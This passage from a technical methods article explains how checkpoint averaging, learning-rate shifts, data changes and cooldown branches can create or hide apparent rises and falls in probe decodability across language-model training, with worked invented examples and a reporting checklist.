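Averaging neighbouring checkpoints should cause a much smaller loss because their weights are so similar. With ρ = 0.99, the calculation above gives a loss of about 2% over eight layers, and with ρ = 0.999 about 0.2%. The effect therefore matters mainly for windows that are very long or cover the earliest part of training, when the weights change most.

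Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, which is also a reason to prefer a plain average to more elaborate merging methods. Qiao and colleagues tested TIES, which was designed to combine models trained on different tasks, on checkpoints from a single run. TIES discards the smallest changes in the weights and any that disagree in sign with the majority of the total change. They measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), on tokens that depend on distant text. The raw final checkpoint scored 3.62, an EMA of the checkpoints 3.47, and the best version of TIES 3.80. They suggest that TIES removes many small changes that accumulate consistently during training.

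The comparison of activation lengths described earlier also reveals this problem. If the ratio falls steadily with depth, signals are fading. Standardising the activations before probing corrects a uniform change of scale and a fixed offset, but it cannot restore a signal that has become small compared with other variation in the layer.

### Correction that differs between stages

Averaging can create a trend of its own if it removes more noise at some stages of training than at others. The most obvious cause is the learning rate. In Ousherovitch and Wang's experiments, the gain from the best mix of final checkpoint and average grew from 0.0008 to 0.0055 bits per byte when the learning rate stopped falling at 15% of its peak instead of 5%. With a different optimiser, the gain grew from 0.0003 to 0.0028. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, merging likewise lost most of its advantage during the long decay.

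As the accuracy model showed, even an averaged series can rise during annealing when the network has learned nothing new. Mixing raw and averaged readings adds another error. Suppose averaging raises a probe's score by 2 points. If a researcher uses raw checkpoints early in training, when she has too few to average, and averaged ones later, the series jumps by 2 points when she switches.

A change in checkpoint spacing can produce a false trend in the averaged series even when the raw series is flat. For noise in directions where the weights take about 1,000 steps to return to their best value, averaging five checkpoints saved 250 steps apart leaves 70% of the noise variance, while averaging five saved 1,000 steps apart leaves 36%. In the accuracy model, with the same values as in the previous section, the raw accuracy stays at 69%, but the averaged accuracy rises by 4 points when the spacing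 widens from 250 to 1,000 steps. If the developers returned to frequent saves near the end of the run, the averaged accuracy would fall back by 4 points, completing a rise and fall that is absent from the raw series.

Published merges often differ this much between stages. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes windows of 12 checkpoints over about 41,000 steps, 16 over 60,000 and 13 over about 12,000, all from late in training. The different windows were no problem for its developers, who were looking for the best model to release. But someone who probed one merge from each group would be comparing networks with very different lags and amounts of remaining noise.

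Averaging can also correct some parts of a network more than others. Ousherovitch and Wang averaged only the matrices inside the network, which hold about 30% of its parameters, and left the rest at their final values. With the learning rate ending at 10% of its peak, this lowered the loss by 0.0020, almost as much as averaging everything (0.0021). Averaging only the other parameters, which include the input embeddings, lowered it by 0.0002. Averaging might therefore add lag to a probe near the embeddings without reducing its noise much, while a probe in the middle of the network would get both effects. That could change which layer looks best, although the experiment measured loss, not decodability.

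Averaging may correct the readings more at some points in training than at others. A researcher can check for this by plotting the difference between the averaged and raw readings over training. If the difference changes when the learning rate schedule, checkpoint spacing or averaging window changes, part of the trend in the averaged readings probably comes from the averaging.

### Windows that cross a change of data

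Developers often change the training data during a run, for example by switching to higher-quality text near the end. An average that spans the switch mixes weights from before and after it. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, merges with the longest window did this for 500 billion tokens after the switch. The learning rate also started to fall at the switch, so a change in a probe's score there could come from the new data, the lower rate or the changing mix of checkpoints in the average.

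The clearest remedy is to omit these readings until the whole window lies after the switch. This leaves a gap of one window, which a researcher can fill with raw checkpoints if she labels them as raw.

Some training schedules change the data gradually, leaving no boundary that an averaging window could avoid. *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model whose developers ordered the data by quality within each of the last three training phases and then averaged the last six checkpoints. *Puro-2B* combines a similar ordering with a constant learning rate late in training. Each checkpoint in such a window has trained on somewhat different data, so even a short average mixes the effects of several levels of quality. A property that depends on the type of text may change steadily across the window, and the averaged model will then lag behind that change, as it does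 with any other real change.

Merging can also hide a decline caused by a change in training data. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) tracks a language model's mean score on more than 50 benchmarks. The score rose while the model trained on a trillion tokens of selected high-quality text, then fell slightly during the next 865 billion tokens, which included longer documents. The developers attribute the fall to the shift in data. They then merged four intermediate checkpoints into a model that scored 0.745, higher than any single checkpoint.

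Merging was a good way for the developers to repair the model, but the merged score at the end would mislead someone studying the model's development, because it would show an improvement over a stage in which the raw model got worse. The report avoids this by plotting the raw scores as a curve and marking the merges separately with stars.

### A network that training never produced

Even an average without these faults is a network that never existed during training. The optimiser never computed a gradient at the averaged weights, and the next step started from the raw ones. Qiao and colleagues use merged checkpoints only for evaluation and continue training from the latest raw checkpoint.

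An average can even have a feature that none of the averaged checkpoints has. For example, the earlier feature whose strength is the product of two weights is absent from a checkpoint where the weights are 1 and 0, and from another where they are 0 and 1. In the average, both weights are 0.5, so the feature has a strength of 0.25. A probe could correctly detect the feature in the averaged network, but that would not show when the raw network learned it, and the feature could not explain what the raw network learned next.

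Nishida and colleagues point out that taking a vote among several checkpoints avoids such artefacts, because training produced every network in the vote. But the result describes the group rather than any single network.

Developers normally anneal or merge a model before releasing it, so hardly anyone would use a raw checkpoint from the stable phase, even though it is a real network. The base model of *Nemotron 3 Super* and the released *Puro-2B* are both averages of checkpoints, and *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* supports using merges to predict annealed performance. The averaged network may therefore be closer than the raw one to what the model would have been had its developers finished it at 50 billion tokens.

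The reply is weaker for a probe than for a benchmark, because an averaged network keeps a small bias and can differ internally from an annealed one that performs equally well. The reply also depends on what developers do, and the German and English model's developers chose a raw checkpoint from the annealing phase over all 22 merges.

Which network to probe therefore depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that a model lost a property during training needs evidence from the raw checkpoints, because those are the networks that training changed. If she claims instead that a model finished at one stage would have had the property and one finished later would not, she needs averaged or cooled-down checkpoints. A drop that appears only in the raw checkpoints would not be enough to support that claim.

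## Deciding whether a rise and fall is real

To decide whether a network really lost a property, a researcher first checks whether the fall in decodability remains after averaging checkpoint weights over several windows. If it does, she trains a few cooldown branches to see whether the fall also remains after annealing. Averaging takes little enough compute to use at every checkpoint, so she can use the results to choose where to run the branches, which take more compute.

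### Plots, windows and labels

The first plot should show the raw score at every checkpoint and the averaged score at the middle of every window. A panel below it, on the same horizontal axis, should show the learning rate and mark each change in the data, the batch size or the checkpoint spacing. If the fall starts where the learning rate changes, it may be a level shift. If it starts where the data changes, the new data may really have made the network lose the property. If the learning rate and the data change together, the plot can't distinguish between these explanations.

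A researcher can repeat the averaging with at least three window sizes, such as 3, 5 and 9 checkpoints. A bump caused by jitter usually changes height, moves or disappears as the window changes. A real fall that takes much longer than the longest window should stay about the same size. If the fall shrinks steadily as the window grows, averaging may be removing noise, or it may be flattening and widening a real but short peak.

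The score can mislead near its maximum. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measure probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC can't exceed 1, so steady progress seems to level off. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the error (1 − AUROC), and so does going from 0.95 to 0.975, although the second gain looks half as large. Wu and Wei therefore plot the error on a logarithmic scale.

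A probe can also do worse because it has too few labels. One of Wu and Wei's probes needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 240 on one with 72 billion. If the checkpoints of one model differ in the same way, a fall may only mean that the probe now needs more labels. Retraining the probes at the peak and in the trough with four times as many labels would test this, because the gap should narrow if a shortage of labels caused the fall.

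Before training any branches, she should write down which stages and layer she will compare and how large a fall would matter.

### A recipe for cooldown branches

She needs one branch for the peak, one for the trough and one for another stage, such as early in the rise. Each branch can last 20% as long as the training before it, so one that starts at step 50,000 ends at step 60,000. The learning rate can follow the one-minus-square-root curve, which halves it after a quarter of the branch and reduces it to a tenth of its starting value after 81%.

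The branch should end at the stage she wants to measure, and it should train on the same batches, in the same order, as the main run did over the same steps. The main run's checkpoint at step 60,000 will then have been trained on the same text as the cooled-down one, and only the learning rate will differ.

Developers who want the best model change the data during the decay. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) uses a separate corpus of higher-quality text for its 100-billion-token decay and describes better data in this phase as a key feature of the warmup-stable-decay schedule. Changing the data in a cooldown branch for probing would again make it hard to separate the effects of data and learning rate.

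The branch also needs the saved optimiser state, since Adam scales its steps using running averages of past gradients. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) did this with public checkpoints in *Latent Taxonomies*, resuming Pythia models partway through training with the original optimiser state and data stream. If the state is missing, the researcher can start a second branch with a fresh optimiser and a constant learning rate, and compare the cooled-down network with the network from that branch.

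A length of 20% is only a starting point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 10–20% of all steps as the usual decay length, and the branch above is within that range, at 17% of its total training. But an image network in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) needed a decay of at least 35% to match a cosine schedule. Doubling the length of one branch would show whether the probe's score has settled.

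Cooled-down checkpoints also lag behind the main run. The learning rate over this curve averages a third of its starting value, so the learning rates over 10,000 steps of cooldown add up to the same total as those over about 3,300 ordinary steps. If progress depends on that total, as in the river-valley model, the network at step 60,000 is only as far along as the main run was at about step 53,300. The peak and the trough therefore need to be well over 10,000 steps apart.

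For a run of 100,000 steps, branches ending at steps 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 take 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 steps. Together they take 30% as many steps as the main run, or 60% with two branches per stage. A branch for each of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints would take 8.4 times as many steps as the main run.

Comparisons between different models suggest that a cooldown usually changes little, with occasional large exceptions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a small language model in eight ways at a constant learning rate and then annealed each version. Seven of the losses changed by 0.017 or less, but the eighth fell by 0.086, from 3.995 to 3.909, and that model overtook another. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) found that decay mostly preserved the ranking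 of different warmup lengths, with some changes at higher peak learning rates. If a single stage of training can be an exception in the same way, annealing a branch from the peak reveals little about how annealing would affect the trough.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected result for each explanation on its own.

| Explanation | Raw checkpoints | Averaged checkpoints | Cooled-down checkpoints |
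|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint jitter | Neighbours differ about as much as the peak and trough do | The bump shrinks, moves or disappears with other windows | No consistent fall |
| Learning-rate level shift | The score changes when the learning rate does, then stays at its new level | The change is smaller, and often smaller still with longer windows | Little or no fall |
| Real loss of the property | Most checkpoints in the trough score below most of those near the peak | The fall remains, though long windows may flatten it | The fall remains |
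| Change caused by annealing itself | The score changes only where the main run anneals | Averages from the stable phase don't show the change | Scores differ from the averaged ones at the same stage, in the same direction each time |
| Probe ceiling | Flat, close to the maximum | Flat, close to the maximum | Flat, though margins or a harder test may still change |

More than one explanation can apply. A real fall of 4 points may look like 7 because of jitter, for example.

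The most useful comparison is between the sizes of the falls. If annealing adds 2 points to every cooled-down score, those points cancel when she subtracts the trough from the peak. The third branch helps her check whether annealing has a similar effect throughout. If the gap between cooled-down and averaged scores is about the same at all three stages, it probably does. If the gap is 2 points at two stages and 7 at the third, the third stage needs a closer look.

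### Annealing can change the representation

A cooled-down network is not simply the raw network with less noise. Some of the evidence comes from effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of activations spreads over. If pᵢ is the share of the total spread in direction i,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38.

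*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* varies the final learning rate while holding training time fixed. For each of six model sizes, it compares three runs with the same batch size and 8 billion training tokens, in which the learning rate ended at 0, 1% or 10% of its peak. The effective rank of the last layer's activations fell as the final rate rose, so more complete annealing left the activations spread over more directions. In contrast, the matrix that turns these activations into a score for each token had a higher effective rank when the rate ended at 10%, although the paper calls the changes in this matrix minimal.

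Training time can't explain these differences, but each setting was run only once at each size, and the models were small, with at most 75 million parameters outside their embeddings. A cosine schedule that ends at 10% also has a higher learning rate throughout the decay than one that ends at zero, which adds up to about 9% more in total, so part of the effect could come from the weights having moved further.

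Larger models show a rise and fall in effective rank during pretraining. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured effective rank across the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. The rank dropped quickly at first, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. OLMo-2-7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction later.

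Li and colleagues did not separate the effects of the learning-rate schedule from those of training time. In both model families, the learning rate decayed after warmup, and the first drop in the measured quantity coincided with warmup. They call their findings primarily correlational.

Two results give reason to doubt that the falling learning rate caused the later contraction. A simplified model with a single, constant learning rate showed the same expansion and contraction, provided that some tokens were more common than others and the network had fewer dimensions than tokens. And in the small models above, a lower final rate went with a higher effective rank, so annealing should work against a contraction. Cooldown branches from several points in a constant-rate run would be a better test than either result.

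A change in effective rank could affect a probe even if the network kept the information. When Li and colleagues kept only the 10 strongest directions of OLMo-2-7B's activations, the model's accuracy on science questions fell from 0.970 to 0.155. Removing only those 10 directions left accuracy at 0.966, so much of what the model needed was in weaker directions. A linear probe's penalty on large coefficients makes weak directions harder for it to read. If a fall disappears when the researcher reduces the penalty, the information was still there but had become harder to read.

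### An invented case with a clear verdict

Suppose a language model trains for 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate on a fixed data mix, and its developers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A researcher trains a probe for past tense and tests it on 4,000 verbs. Accuracy seems to peak around step 60,000 and reach a trough around step 90,000. She decides in advance that a fall of less than 2 points would not matter.

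The highest raw score near the peak is 83.6% and the lowest in the trough is 76.0%, a difference of 7.6 points. Choosing the extremes exaggerates the fall, so she compares the means of five neighbouring scores instead. She also averages the weights of five checkpoints at each stage and trains two cooldown branches per stage with different batch orders.

| Step | Raw, mean of five scores | Averaged checkpoint | Cooled-down, two branches |
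|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 72.5% | 75.4% | 77.9%, 77.3% |
| 60,000 | 82.1% | 85.4% | 88.1%, 87.5% |
| 90,000 | 77.5% | 80.7% | 82.9%, 83.3% |

The fall is 4.6 points in the raw means and 4.7 in both the averaged and the cooled-down networks. Averaging over three checkpoints gives a fall of 4.7 points, and averaging over nine gives 4.6. The raw means are 5 to 6 points below the cooled-down networks' scores at all three stages, so noise lowers the scores by a similar amount throughout and can't explain the fall.

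The error bars need to cover both the choice of verbs and the variation between branches. In a typical pair of cooled-down networks, the probe is right about 350 verbs only at the peak and 162 only in the trough. The difference, 188 of 4,000, is the fall of 4.7 points, and its standard error is

√(350 + 162 − 188²/4000) / 4000 = 0.0056

which gives a 95% interval of ±1.1 points. Branches from the same stage differ by 0.4 to 0.6 points. With only two per stage, this adds an uncertainty of about ±1.2 points to the difference between two stages. Combining the two as √(1.1² + 1.2²) gives ±1.6, so the fall is between 3.1 and 6.3 points.

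The whole interval is above 2 points, and accuracy on random labels is the same at both stages. She concludes that the fall is real and that past tense became harder for a linear probe to recover at this layer of this model. The information may have moved to another layer, which she can check using the same networks. She would have to repeat the training run to find out whether other models show the same fall.

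### An invented case in which averaging and cooldown disagree

Now suppose the probe separates Danish from Norwegian sentences, and the developers triple the learning rate at step 70,000. The checkpoints, stages and uncertainty are the same as before.

| Network | Step 60,000 | Step 90,000 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, mean of five scores | 81.0% | 74.4% | 6.6 |
| Average of 3 checkpoints | 83.5% | 78.6% | 4.9 |
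| Average of 5 checkpoints | 84.5% | 80.6% | 3.9 |
| Average of 9 checkpoints | 85.4% | 82.8% | 2.6 |
| Cooled-down, mean of two branches | 87.2% | 86.6% | 0.6 |

Averaging alone would suggest a real fall of 3 to 5 points. The cooled-down networks show almost none, and with an uncertainty of ±1.6 they rule out one of more than 2.2 points. The pattern fits a level shift. Tripling the rate increased the noise, and averaging removed only part of it because the remaining noise was in directions where the weights change slowly. (The raw and averaged numbers come from the accuracy model described earlier, with no change in the property.)

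But the trough's branch may have relearned the difference between the languages. Although it trained on the same text as the main run, a network can learn things at a low learning rate that it doesn't learn at a high one. To test this, she trains another branch to step 90,000 and replaces all Danish and Norwegian text with other text. This branch scores 85.9%, so the network recovered most of its accuracy without training on either language, and the information was probably in its weights all along. She concludes that the higher learning rate caused most or all of the fall.

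A low score on the filtered branch would have been harder to interpret, because removing the text can itself make a model forget. Sobotka and colleagues trained Pythia and OLMo-2 models on facts about invented creatures that belonged to hidden groups. For the first 5,000 of 10,000 steps, 4 of the 32 sequences in each batch contained these facts. The models learned to expect members of a group to share properties, but lost this tendency after the facts stopped appearing in training. The researchers measured the tendency from the probabilities the models gave to different words, not with a probe.

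The same design could test the whole procedure. A researcher could add invented facts to the training data, remove them later in the run, and check whether the averaged and annealed checkpoints both show the resulting fall.

### Why the OLMo-3 results are hard to interpret

Wu and Wei probed checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, a public language model, to see whether their activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They used up to a million labels and averaged results over three random draws of the training data. Lower error means higher decodability.

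| Checkpoint | Probe error |
|---|---|
| Stage 1, step 10,000 | 0.286 |
| End of stage 1, step 1,413,814 | 0.151 |
| End of stage 2, another 47,684 steps | 0.105 |
| Released base model | 0.111 |

Stage 2 was only about 3% as long as stage 1, but it reduced the error by 0.046, about a third as much as training from step 10,000 to the end of stage 1 did. Better data, a falling learning rate or a merge of several checkpoints could have caused this. Wu and Wei do not report the data, learning rate or merging for each stage, so their results can't separate these causes. The pattern is similar in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose error fell from 0.103 at the end of stage 1 to 0.072 at release.

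From the end of stage 2 to the released 7B model, the error rises by 0.006. Plotted as decodability, the four readings rise and then fall slightly. The three draws show how the error varies with the probe's training examples, but each stage is represented by only one set of weights. A difference this small could come from jitter, further training, or how the developers produced the released model. Someone who knew the data, schedule and averaging at each point could at least decide which of these to test.

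### What a paper should report

A paper that claims a rise and fall in decodability should give readers enough information to check the other explanations:

- The step, token count, learning rate, batch size and data mix at every checkpoint, and whether each network is raw, averaged, cooled-down or a merge that the developers released.
- The raw scores at all checkpoints, plotted with the averaged ones.
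- For each average, the checkpoints in it, their shares, the window and the lag, along with the loss of the averaged network and of its members.
- The results with at least three windows, including any in which the fall disappears.
- For each cooldown branch, its starting point, length, decay curve, final learning rate and data, whether it resumed the optimiser's state, and how many times the researcher repeated it.
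- The layer, type of probe, penalty and number of labels, and how the researcher chose them.
- The scores of control probes. Besides the untrained-network and random-label controls, *Learning to Read Out* uses a probe that sees only the words of the prompt and one trained on random numbers. In most of its tests, it also keeps prompts that share a noun or a pair of names in the same part of the data, so that a probe can't score well by recognising them.
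- The model's own answers, if the paper makes claims about behaviour. When *Learning to Read Out* raised the learning rate of only the matrix that produces the output scores, small models' answers caught up with the probes sooner, with little effect on the final loss.
- The size of the fall in raw, averaged and cooled-down networks, with error bars that cover both the test examples and the branches, and the smallest fall that the researcher had decided would matter.
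- The number of separate training runs that show the fall.
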